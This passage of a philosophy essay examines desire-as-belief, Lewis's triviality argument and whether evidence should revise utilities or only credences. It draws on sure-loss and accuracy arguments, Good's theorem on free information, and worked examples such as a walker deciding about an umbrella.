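Hájek and Pettit therefore look for theories of value that make "good" or "right" depend on the speaker or agent. One is the subjectivism described by G. E. Moore, on which "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it. A familiar objection is that two people who disagree about the bridge would then only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that if both assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake, so they still have something to discuss. They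 also consider theories on which the right act for a person is the one that maximizes expected goodness, given her credences. "Right" then depends on her credences, just as "rational" does in decision theory.

Neither kind of theory gives much support to utility revision. If "good" means "I approve of it", the resident finds out that the bridge is good by finding out what she already approves of, so she can't use that belief to decide what to approve of. If an act is right when it maximizes expected goodness, a forecast of flooding may make a different act right, but only by changing how likely she thinks each result is. Hájek and Pettit concede that their way around Lewis's result may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. They suggest that Hume meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires, and that Lewis's result supports him on that point.

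### Rejecting invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance because it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory if the tautology's desirability never changes. On that assumption, a proposition that becomes certain ends up with the same desirability as the tautology, as fish did for the dinner guest. Bradley and Stefánsson find this intuitive, because people don't get excited about news they already know or make sacrifices to bring about what is already true.

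The resident's case shows how this removes the contradiction. Let the tautology's desirability be 1/2. After she reads the register, the desirability of the bridge is 2/3 and that of no bridge is 1/6, so their probability-weighted average is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2, as it should be. If she then learns that the council will build the bridge, its desirability falls to 1/2 because it is no longer news. Her credence that the bridge is good also falls to 1/2, because the council's decision is enough to explain why it was on the register.

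The two numbers agree here only because of the figures chosen. Suppose she had been 90% confident that a bridge would be good if the council built it. When she learned that the council had decided to build it, her credence that it was good would be 0.9, but its desirability would still fall to 1/2. If the content of "good" is fixed, the thesis implies that she should be exactly 50% confident that anything she learns is good, whether a new bridge or a new war. So rejecting invariance isn't enough, and the content of "good" has to change too.

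The escape from Lewis's contradiction also depends on the choice of scale that Schwarz pointed out. If the agent holds fixed the values of the detailed possibilities instead of the value of the tautology, invariance is true and the contradiction returns. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that a believer in objective value may find it strange that something's goodness varies with its probability. They reply that only the numbers vary, while the ranking of possible worlds stays the same. This answers the worry, but it also means the changes they allow when the agent learns A are not revisions of utility.

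They also object to Lewis's defence of invariance, because his fully specific propositions would have to include a claim about their own goodness. Someone can think that rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good, and desire-as-belief does not require her to have one.

They also don't want to save the thesis in Lewis's form, which equates how desirable something is with the probability that it is good. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, are drowning. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but the probability that saving Ann is good is already close to 1, so the probability for saving both can't be twice as high. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann was good and 95% sure that saving both was, saving both would be only about 6% more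 desirable. If there were six friends in the water, and saving all of them was about six times as desirable as saving one, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than about 1/6.

The example shows that goodness must have more than two levels. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness:

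Des(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i given A).

Broome thinks followers and opponents of Hume can both accept this, since they disagree only about what makes a world good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is Jeffrey's formula with the possible worlds grouped by their value. They too have to let the content of the goodness propositions change. Learning A can't change any probability given A, so if those propositions kept the same content, learning A could never change A's desirability, and invariance would be true.

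Their proposal is therefore related to Hájek and Pettit's, although they think Lewis's original argument fails even without it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, has since proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. So moving from belief to expectation doesn't protect the view from triviality results.

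### Evidence about facts and evidence about value

The resident's register is an odd source of evidence because it doesn't show whether the bridge is listed for its merits or because of the council's plans. Bradley and List show that separating facts from values avoids the conflict without giving up invariance. They represent each possible world as having two parts, the non-evaluative facts and the facts about value. If an agent treats the two parts as independent, desire-as-belief and invariance are consistent for purely factual propositions, and remain so whatever further facts she learns.

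The drawback of this solution is that factual evidence never changes her beliefs about value. Once she has considered a complete description of the facts, no further factual discovery will change how much she desires that description to be true. This is very close to the standard rule that she should keep her utilities fixed.

Bradley and List don't think that facts and values are always independent. Their conclusion is that three claims can't all be true:

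- An agent always desires something to the degree that she believes it desirable.
- Learning that something is true never changes how much she desires it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable.

Followers of Hume can reject the first claim, and defenders of desire-as-belief can reject either of the others. They argue that invariance loses its appeal if there is a correlation. For example, a decathlete who is better at the high jump than at sprinting may prefer a standard of athletic merit that favours high-jumpers. If she supposes that she will sprint well after all, she may prefer one that favours sprinters. What she learns about her results thus affects which standard she would like to be correct, though presumably not which standard is correct.

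### A possible error in the updating argument

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, grants invariance and looks for the mistake elsewhere. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that its negation would be. By desire-as-belief, H therefore has a desirability of 1 and its negation has 0. Jeffrey's formula then gives the tautology a desirability of P(H). On the supposition that A is true, this becomes

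Des(A) = P(H given A),

and by desire-as-belief again,

P(A is good) = P(H given A).

If Campbell is right, "a bridge would be good" does not have its own column in the resident's table. Her credence in it is her credence that things will be good, conditional on the council building the bridge. Supposing a second time that the council builds it makes no difference, so the equation that Lewis showed to be unstable is always true. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating "A" and "A is good" as logically independent.

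Campbell acknowledges a weakness in this reply. In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis had argued that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a given conditional probability. If he was right, there is no such proposition as "A is good" for the thesis to be about. Campbell thinks this would be a new argument against desire-as-belief, and that it would rest on controversial results.

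Collins offers a proposition whose probability could match the desirability of the bridge, namely that if the council were to build it, the result would be good. For the two to match, the agent must use imaging instead of conditionalizing when she supposes that the council builds the bridge. Imaging moves the probability of each world without the bridge to the most similar world with it, and some defenders of causal decision theory use it to evaluate acts. The proposal avoids Lewis's contradiction, but a version with only two levels of goodness still gives the wrong answer about Ann and Bob.

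Under Campbell's formula, evidence can change probabilities but not utilities, whether or not the proposition exists. Jeffrey's theory gives P(H given A) for an agent who assigns a utility of 1 to every good world and 0 to every other. When she receives evidence, she conditionalizes, which may change the probability of H given A but doesn't change the utilities of 1 and 0.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

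Even if Lewis's argument fails, people's actual desires may not respond to evidence in the way that beliefs do. The philosopher Alex Gregory thinks they do, because he thinks desires are beliefs. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (Gregory, 2017), he proposes that to want to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, that is, a consideration that counts in its favour. He sets Lewis's argument aside there and relies on everyday examples. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. If you want to vote Conservative, someone might change your mind by showing you that there are no good reasons to do so.

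The main rival is the quasi-perceptual view, on which a desire is an appearance of value. On this view, to want a coffee is for it to seem good to you, much as a wall seems red. Appearances can persist even when we know they are false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Likewise, someone may still want a third coffee while believing that it will only make her sick.

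*Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (Gregory, 2018) objects that this view makes desires too unresponsive to reasoning. Reasoning does not change the colour a wall appears to have, but people constantly acquire and lose desires by working out what would achieve their goals. Desires can also be irrational, as when someone would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, rather go by plane than stay at home, and rather stay at home than go by train. A viewer would not be irrational for seeing an illusion in which three lines formed a similar circle.

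McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that evidence can affect desires indirectly. To want a coffee, a person needs some idea of what coffee is like, which comes from beliefs, perceptions and imaginings. If she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, she will imagine the coffee mixed with mint, and it may stop seeming attractive. Losing the desire makes sense given what she remembered, even though she hasn't inferred a new one. But the desire may also survive, because her capacity to recognize value is partly independent of her beliefs. McCormack suggests that bodily pleasures trigger this capacity especially easily, which would explain why appetites so often persist against a person's better judgement.

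### A phobia and a craving

Suppose a man is terrified of house spiders. He would bet his savings that the one on the carpet is harmless, but he badly wants to leave the room. Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, and he can treat this case the same way. The man's fear is a feeling, and he may want to leave because he correctly believes that staying will be horrible. Evidence that the spider is harmless doesn't count against that belief, so we should expect the desire to survive it.

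One could test Gregory's explanation by offering the man a pill that would end his fear at once. If he would happily take it and sit down again, the explanation is a good one. But if he would still want to leave, or wants the spider kept out of an empty room he will never enter, Gregory would have to say he believes there is some other reason to avoid the spider. That is hard to reconcile with his willingness to bet. The quasi-perceptual view needs no such belief, because the spider can still seem like something to get away from. This view also fits the finding that handling spiders often helps people with this phobia more than reading about them does. On McCormack's account, reading may correct a belief without changing the man's habit of picturing spiders as a threat.

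The quasi-perceptual view explains less well why it is reasonable for him to leave. Gregory points out that someone who knows that two lines are equal should ignore how they look when betting on their lengths. If the man's desire were only an appearance that he knew to be false, he should ignore it too. Leaving is reasonable because he will panic if he stays, and he believes that this is a reason to leave.

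Cravings are harder for Gregory to explain when the person sees no reason to satisfy them. In a review of Gregory's book *Desire as Belief*, Milona describes a person who has been working in the hot sun and sees a vat of paint. Its colour and creamy texture remind him of a strawberry smoothie, and he feels strongly inclined to drink it, even though he knows that it would taste awful and is convinced that he has no reason to.

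Gregory could say that the man's beliefs are inconsistent, like those of an ascetic who thinks pleasure is worthless but sees a reason to enjoy a particular pleasure. Milona finds this implausible here because it would make the man extremely incoherent about a single vat of paint. Gregory could instead say that the man is thirsty but has no desire to drink the paint. But the paint itself looks delicious to him, so he is aware of more than a dry throat. Milona is inclined to call this a desire, and to treat it as an appearance of reasons rather than a belief in them, but allows that Gregory might have grounds for classing it as something close to a desire.

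Whether the craving counts as a desire matters if the man gives in to it. Gregory argues for his theory partly from the premise that only desires motivate action. If the craving makes the man drink, then on this theory he must have a desire to drink, and so a belief that he has some reason to. Perhaps he believes that a mouthful would end the craving. If he has no such belief, the case counts against Gregory's theory. The quasi-perceptual view explains the craving more easily, but it gives no reason to assign a high utility to drinking paint. A man who would pay a friend to take the vat away before he weakens arguably values drinking the paint very little, even if it looks delicious to him.

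### Revised utilities or revised beliefs about value

Many desires clearly respond to what people learn about value, whichever theory is right about the difficult cases. Suppose a diner usually orders chicken and knows exactly how farmers raise the birds. She thinks there is a 20% chance that their suffering matters morally. She values the chicken dinner at −10 if it does and at 5 if it doesn't, so the dinner's desirability is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. A philosopher's argument raises her credence that the suffering matters to 80%. The dinner's desirability falls to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7, and she orders something else.

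Collins, following Jeffrey, distinguishes doxastic changes, in which the agent's probabilities change, from valuational changes, in which the underlying values of the possible worlds change. The diner's change is doxastic if her outcomes include facts about value, because their utilities, −10 and 5, stay the same. This is another use of fine-graining, and it resembles the case of Pettigrew's Effie, who treated her utilities as estimates of objective value. But if outcomes include only non-evaluative facts, the diner already knew all of them, and the evidence has lowered her utility for one fully described dinner from 2 to −7.

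A defender of utility revision can argue for the second description on the grounds that suffering, if it matters at all, presumably matters necessarily. There would then be no possible world in which the chickens suffer just as much and it doesn't matter, so one of the diner's two outcomes would be impossible. In reply to a similar worry, Bradley and List say that a theory of rational agents should include whatever is possible as far as the agent knows. The diner doesn't know which moral theory is correct, so by this standard both outcomes should be included.

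What she cares about also matters. If she cares whether she is doing wrong, a list of non-evaluative facts does not fully describe an outcome. Perhaps she doesn't care about wrongness as such, and the argument has made her care about chickens. As with the employer who favoured men, one could find out by asking her, before she heard the argument, how much she would want the dinner if the suffering did matter. If she would already have recoiled from it, the argument has changed only her beliefs.

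An agent who satisfies Broome's version of the thesis will always give that answer, as long as the content of "good" stays fixed. She already desires an outcome to degree i on the supposition that it is good to degree i, so evidence about value can change only how likely she thinks each degree is. Suppose the diner instead says she would enjoy the chicken just as much even if its suffering mattered, but loses her appetite for it when the philosopher convinces her that it does. Her utilities have changed, as desire-as-belief implies they should. But they already failed to match her beliefs about value before she heard the argument, because she wanted the dinner no less on the supposition that it was bad.

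## Whether anything justifies updating beliefs but not desires

The first of Vassend's two puzzles in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* is what could justify updating probabilities but not utilities in response to evidence. He answers that nothing does, and thinks there are good arguments for updating both. He adds that this answer raises the second puzzle.

Anyone who agrees with him has to explain how the two kinds of updating fit together, because an agent can't simply do both. Suppose the walker conditionalizes on a forecast of clear weather, and her credence in dry weather rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If she also multiplies her utilities by the likelihoods, 0.8 for dry weather and 0.2 for rain, she counts the forecast twice and acts as if she were 94% sure of dry weather, since 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) is about 0.94.

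Under the standard rule, evidence should change credences but not utilities. An argument can support changing credences without supporting fixed utilities. Everyone agrees that desires in Jeffrey's sense respond to evidence, so they are not at issue here. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, traces Lewis's argument against desire-as-belief to a difference between the rules for changing beliefs and desires. But the rule for desirability, Des_new(A) = Des_old(A and E), holds only if the agent keeps her utilities fixed, so it can't justify keeping them fixed.

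### Direction of fit

Perhaps beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers say that beliefs should fit the world, as the record should fit the purchases, and that the world should fit desires, as the purchases should fit the list. If so, evidence could show that a belief is mistaken but not that a desire is.

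Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that anyone can make the idea of direction of fit precise enough to explain what beliefs and desires are. They focus on Michael Smith's proposal that, roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose her to make p true. But an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The proposal could count only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate, but it would then use the notion of belief to explain what belief is. And a fair-weather fan may really want her team to win but stop wanting this once the team starts losing.

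Whether to update is a question about what people should do, so a normative account of direction of fit may seem more relevant. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends one, after raising objections to Smith's analysis and to a rival by Lloyd Humberstone. But if "desires need not fit the world" is a basic norm, it nearly restates the standard rule. Sobel and Copp argue that a normative difference between beliefs and desires must rest on some other difference, just as a murder is wrong because of further facts about the killing.

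The difference may lie in what a person gains by changing each attitude. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should retain beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer supports them. One of his reasons is that they could otherwise manipulate their evidence to become more confident of desirable things they can't control. Being more confident of good news doesn't make it true, but the case of desires is less clear, because someone who learns to like what she already has does get more of what she wants. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, asks whether changing one's desires to fit the world is as reasonable as changing the world to fit one's desires. If so, the fox isn't imprudent to stop wanting the grapes he can't reach. But he would be changing his tastes because it suits him,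 without evidence that the grapes were worse than he had thought.

Direction of fit excludes one bad reason for revising a utility, which is that the outcome won't happen. A forecast of rain, for example, is no reason to value dry strolls less. Other reasons are harder to exclude. The shopper may reread his recipe, see that it calls for oil, and cross out the butter. His list was wrong, but not because it differed from what was in his basket. Anscombe's example is compatible with two views about which desires can be wrong in this way. A follower of Hume will say that only derived desires can be, since a fundamental desire has nothing like a recipe to match. Someone who thinks desires answer to beliefs about value will say that fundamental desires can be too, because they can fail to match those beliefs.

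### Sure losses

Someone who can foresee a change in her tastes may seem easy to exploit. Suppose a collector has reserved painting B, which she will take home at the end of the year. In January she values painting A at 5 and B at 2, so she pays a dealer 1 to reserve A instead. By June her taste has changed, as she knew it would, and she values A at 2 and B at 5, so she pays the dealer another 1 to swap back. She has now paid 2 and has the same painting reserved as at the start.

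She can avoid the loss if she knows in January that the dealer will offer to swap back. She can then work out that buying A will leave her with B and a bill of 2, worth 2 − 2 = 0 by her January values, while refusing leaves her with B at no cost, worth 2. So she refuses, and in June she is happy with the painting she has. But she still can't get A, the painting she wants in January. By her January values, she should be willing to pay up to 3 for a contract that irrevocably reserved A, much as Parfit's nobleman signed away his estates.

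If the second offer takes her by surprise, she loses 2, but so can someone whose values never change. A tourist might pay 1 to exchange a hired umbrella for sunglasses after hearing a forecast, and another 1 to change back when the barometer falls. The tourist has made no mistake, because she couldn't have known that the barometer would contradict the forecast. Losing money is a sign of irrationality only if someone could have seen from the start that her own plans would lead to it.

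The collector's case is therefore a stronger objection to foreseeable revisions than to unforeseeable ones. Suppose she had thought that her preference for A, now worth 3 to her, was equally likely to grow to 7 or to become a preference for B worth 1. These possibilities average to her present preference, and no dealer could count on selling her both swaps.

In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) draws a related distinction for beliefs, between predicting a change and implementing it. He rejects the sure-loss argument for van Fraassen's reflection principle as fallacious, but argues that implementing a change of probability that violates the principle is irrational under suitable conditions. He derives conditionalization as a special case, so he thinks rationality requires it under suitable conditions but not universally. A similar distinction is plausible for desires. The patient makes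 no mistake in predicting that painkillers will leave her with a craving, but she would make one if she could easily avoid the craving and didn't.

The sure-loss argument for conditionalization itself uses bets. Suppose the walker's credence in dry weather given a clear forecast is 0.8, but she plans to raise her credence only to 0.6 if the forecast is clear. Before the forecast, a bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs £80 and pays £100 if the weather stays dry, with a refund if the forecast isn't clear. The second costs £5 and pays £10 if the forecast is clear, which she thinks 50% likely. If the forecast is clear, he buys the first bet back for £60, a price she now considers fair. She loses £20 on that bet and makes £5 on the other, a net loss of £15. If the forecast isn't clear, she loses £5.

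A walker who responds to the forecast by changing her utilities instead of her credences escapes this trap. After a clear forecast, her credences in rain and dry weather are still 0.5 each, but a pound now has a utility of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather. Selling the first bet back for £80 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 80 = 40. Keeping it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, which is also 40. So she won't accept less than £80, and the bookmaker makes no profit. He can exploit her only through her prices, which are the same as a conditionalizer's.

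More general arguments from choice have the same limitation. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites a result that conditionalization is the only dynamically consistent way to update in Savage's framework. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something, she makes the choices she had planned to make. But if utilities can vary with the state, which Savage's framework doesn't allow, the walker who reweights is dynamically consistent too.

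Pettigrew's blog post *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) justifies choosing by "evidentially-truncated" expected utility. An agent who chooses this way keeps her old probabilities but leaves out of the sum every state that the evidence excludes. This ranks options the same way conditionalization does, whether she leaves a state out because she thinks it impossible or because she no longer cares what happens in it.

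Sure-loss arguments thus count against an agent who both revises her utilities in a foreseeable direction and trades without looking ahead. They don't rule out all utility revision, and they are no reason to put a forecast into one's credences instead of one's utilities.

### Accuracy and aptness

Accuracy arguments explain better why evidence should change beliefs. They are modelled on decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, but they evaluate credences by how well they represent the world. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Before the walker hears the forecast, she can work out that if it is clear, a credence of x in dry weather will have an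 expected score of

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x².

This is 0.25 if her credence stays at 0.5 and 0.16 if it rises to 0.8, and no other credence does better than 0.8.

In *Justifying conditionalization* (2006), Greaves and Wallace prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Briggs and Pettigrew have an argument that doesn't rely on expectations. As Pettigrew summarizes it in *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019), if someone's earlier and later credences violate conditionalization, some alternative pair is guaranteed to be better overall. Pettigrew notes that such arguments directly concern how a person plans to update, not what she does when a particular piece of evidence arrives.

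The two walkers differ in expected accuracy, even though the bookmaker could not tell them apart. The one who keeps her credence at 0.5 and adjusts her utilities should expect to be less accurate than the one who conditionalizes. This is a reason, independent of choice, to update one's credences on the forecast. But it is not a reason to keep one's utilities fixed, since someone could have perfectly accurate credences about the weather and still change her mind every hour about how much she likes strolls.

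Justifying the other half of the standard rule in the same way would require a standard for desires to match. Williams (2023) proposes one in *Aptness and means-end coherence*. His example is a painful diaphragm massage that he paid for because of its benefits to his posture and sports performance. His desire for the massage was instrumental, since he wanted it for its effects and didn't want the pain for its own sake. Williams calls a person's intrinsic desires her sensibility, and represents it with a function M that assigns a value to each complete possible world. The actual value of a proposition is the value M assigns to the world that would result if the proposition were true. An instrumental desire is apt if its strength is close to the actual value of its object, just as a credence is accurate if it is close to the truth.

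Williams measures the gap by squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, and adding up the results. Suppose a friend offers the walker two tickets for the same prize, which is worth 10 to her. One wins if it rains and the other if it stays dry, and a losing ticket is worth nothing. Whatever the weather, her inaptness is (7 − 10)² + (7 − 0)² = 58 if she desires each ticket to degree 7, but only 25 + 25 = 50 if she desires each to degree 5. He calls desires like the pair of 7s aptness-dominated, because some other set of desires is certain to be closer to the actual values.

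He then applies a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's to show that an agent avoids domination only if her desires satisfy

u(p) = Σ c(if p were true, w would be actual) × M(w)

for some probability function c, where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. This is the formula of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The dominance argument alone doesn't show that c represents the agent's own credences. Williams adds a premise from the philosophy of mind, which is that whatever plays the role of credences in her practical reasoning is her credences.

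His argument concerns coherence at a single time, but one can extend it to updating. Once the walker's credence in dry weather is 0.8, a desire of strength x to leave the umbrella at home has an expected inaptness of 0.8 × (x − 10)² + 0.2 × x². This is lowest when x is 8, which is the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home after she conditionalizes. So derived desires have their own standard, and they must respond to evidence to meet it.

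The same standard counts against reweighting. If p is a complete description of a world, its actual value is the value M gives that world. Suppose the walker's sensibility gives 6 to a dry stroll with an umbrella and 6 to a wet one. If the forecast leads her to value the first at 4.8 and the second at 1.2, her desires no longer match her sensibility, whatever the weather. No change of scale can fix this, because her sensibility ranks the two strolls equally.

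But there is nothing for her sensibility itself to match. The graduate's present sensibility gives acting 8 and the civil service 4. Judged by it, her later values of 2 and 10 would have an inaptness of 36 + 36 = 72. Her present values would have the same inaptness judged by her later sensibility. Desires that match a sensibility get the best possible score, 0, when judged by it, so aptness gives her no reason either to change her sensibility or to keep it.

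An objective standard of value would change this. Williams considers a hedonist, who thinks a world's goodness depends only on the pleasure and pain in it. The hedonist can replace M with a function that measures this goodness. Any desires that differed from that function would then be aptness-dominated, even if they were coherent and matched everything the agent cared about. An agent who accepted this standard would have a reason to correct her utilities when she found that they departed from it. But Williams points out that the argument would no longer be about coherence alone, because it presupposes a view about what is valuable.

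Williams also considers scoring beliefs and desires together by adding inaccuracy to inaptness. The problem is again that desires have no natural unit. Multiplying all of them by 10 multiplies their inaptness by 100 but leaves the inaccuracy of the credences the same. If one person has more accurate credences and another has more apt desires, the choice of unit may determine who does better overall. Unless differences in belief are comparable with differences in desire, we can't use a combined score to judge whether evidence does more good for beliefs or for desires.

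### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who conditionalizes, keeps her utilities fixed, and chooses the best act once she has learned. In symbols,

Σ P(E) × (highest expected utility given E) ≥ highest expected utility now,

where the sum runs over the different things she might learn. The reason is that she can always ignore the information and do what she would have done anyway.

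The walker's best option before the forecast, for example, is to take her umbrella, which gets her 6. If she waits, the forecast has a 50% chance of being clear, in which case she will leave the umbrella and expect 8. Otherwise she will take it and get 6. Waiting is therefore worth 7 to her.

If she counted the forecast twice, by updating both her credences and her utilities, she could be worse off for hearing it. Suppose that taking the umbrella is worth 9 to her instead of 6. After a clear forecast, leaving it has an expected utility of 8, so she should still take it. But if she updates both, she will act as if dry weather were 94% likely and leave the umbrella, because leaving it will seem to be worth 9.4. Before the forecast, she can see that hearing it will give her 8 half of the time and 9 the other half. The average is 8.5, which is less than the 9 she would get by taking the umbrella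 without hearing the forecast.

This partly answers Vassend's first puzzle, at least for forecasts and similar evidence. Accuracy requires the walker to update her credences on the forecast. If she then updated her utilities on it too, she would give it too much weight and would expect to make worse choices. Neither consideration is enough alone, because accuracy has no bearing on utilities, and an agent who only reweights her utilities gains as much from free information as a conditionalizer.

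The proof of Good's theorem assumes that a person will evaluate outcomes the same way after learning as before, so the theorem is less useful against someone whose values really change. It doesn't apply to the diner who thought that a free piece of durian might alter her values, and she had a reason to refuse it. Using the theorem to show that she ought to keep her utilities fixed would assume what it is meant to prove.

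Revising utilities does have a drawback, because an agent who knows her utilities will stay fixed never has to avoid free information to protect her present values. But avoiding it isn't always a fault. Most people would think it sensible to stay away from a cult's free lectures, even if they might learn something there. The theorem rules out careless revisions such as double counting, but it doesn't settle whether the graduate should adopt the values she will have at forty.

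### What beliefs do besides guiding choice

Beliefs affect what surprises people, and people also use them to inform one another and to explain what they see. If a farmer hoping for rain asks the reweighting walker about the weather, she can sincerely tell him only that rain is 50% likely. She has used what she learned to change how much she values her own strolls, which doesn't help the farmer or explain why her neighbours have hung out their washing.

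She could recover the information by comparing the changes in her utilities. Outcomes in dry weather have kept 0.8 of their value and outcomes in rain have kept 0.2, so she could work out that dry weather is four times as likely as rain and tell the farmer. But she would then be using her multipliers as credences.

Suppose an agent responds to evidence by reweighting her utilities instead of updating her credences. She reads that a Roman siege lasted three years, not two as she had thought. Nothing she values depends on the siege's length, so none of her current choices has to change. Yet she has learned something, and if a quiz offered a prize for the right answer, she would want to say three years. To be ready for that, she must store a number for each possible length and apply it to any prize that might depend on it. These numbers are assigned to states of the world rather than to particular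 goods, respond to evidence, and combine with whatever she wants, as credences do.

On Williams's premise about credences, these numbers would count as her credences, whatever she called them. Sobel and Copp reach a compatible view for different reasons. They suggest that if beliefs and desires differ in function, they differ in a variety of roles, including their roles in inference, and not only in direction of fit. So if the walker uses the multipliers in inference and conversation as well as in choice, she has changed her beliefs and is only recording the change in an unusual way. If she uses them only for choice, she will make the same choices as a conditionalizer but will be worse at everything else beliefs are for.

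Economists who treat only preferences as observable would object to this appeal to belief. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes their view but does not endorse it.

Suppose we can determine a man's beliefs without assuming how much he values money in each state. His preferences then also determine what the authors call his "actual" utility function, which stays the same when he updates his beliefs on new information about the states. Beliefs and utilities can therefore be distinguished to some extent even when utilities depend on the state. But the authors describe an agent who has responded to information by changing his beliefs, which doesn't show that he would be wrong to start caring more about money. The other uses of belief likewise show that reweighting can't fully replace learning, but they don't rule out his revising how much he values anything.

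### Rivals to conditionalization

Vassend also disputes the rule for beliefs. In *On the Ecological and Internal Rationality of Bayesian Conditionalization* (2021, published in a journal in 2026), he argues that conditionalization is less rational than other well-motivated rules in some common scenarios, even in simple situations and for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He makes this claim about both ecological and internal rationality. Roughly, an updating rule is ecologically rational if it serves the agent well in her actual environment, and internally rational if it makes sense from her own point of view.

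Conditionalization could fail ecologically, since Greaves and Wallace's theorem concerns what an agent expects given her prior credences, and these may be badly wrong. Suppose that, contrary to what the walker thinks, only half of clear forecasts are followed by dry weather. If she conditionalizes, her credence of 0.8 will have an average Brier score of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. If she ignores the forecasts, her score will be 0.25. She can't know this in advance, and conditionalizing is still the better plan by her own credences.

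The claim about internal rationality is more controversial, because it implies that conditionalization lacks the advantage it seems to keep in the walker's case. Alongside it, Vassend argues for a broader notion of rationality than formal epistemologists usually assume, one that gives less importance to principles such as maximizing expected utility. Someone who thinks a rule is internally rational whenever it maximizes expected accuracy has a reason to resist his conclusion.

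Vassend's earlier paper, *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019), treats conditionalization as one member of a much larger family of rules. Each rule combines a hypothesis's prior probability with scores for how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results. Conditionalization uses likelihoods as the scores and multiplies them by the prior. Vassend thinks other scores may suit scientists better when they compare idealized models, all of which they know to be false. The probabilities they assign to such models can't be credences that the models are true.

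If he is right, a defender of the standard rule can't say that there is one correct way to update beliefs and none to update desires. But the rivals he describes are also rules for updating beliefs, and an agent who adopted one of them could still keep her utilities fixed. She could also keep her credences fixed and adjust her utilities to match. Suppose a more cautious rule moved the walker's credence in dry weather only to 0.7. She would make the same choices if she kept her credence at 0.5 and multiplied her utilities by 1.4 in dry weather and by 0.6 in rain. Her answer to the farmer would still be unhelpful. And neither conditionalization nor any of its rivals settles whether the graduate should start caring about security before she is forty.
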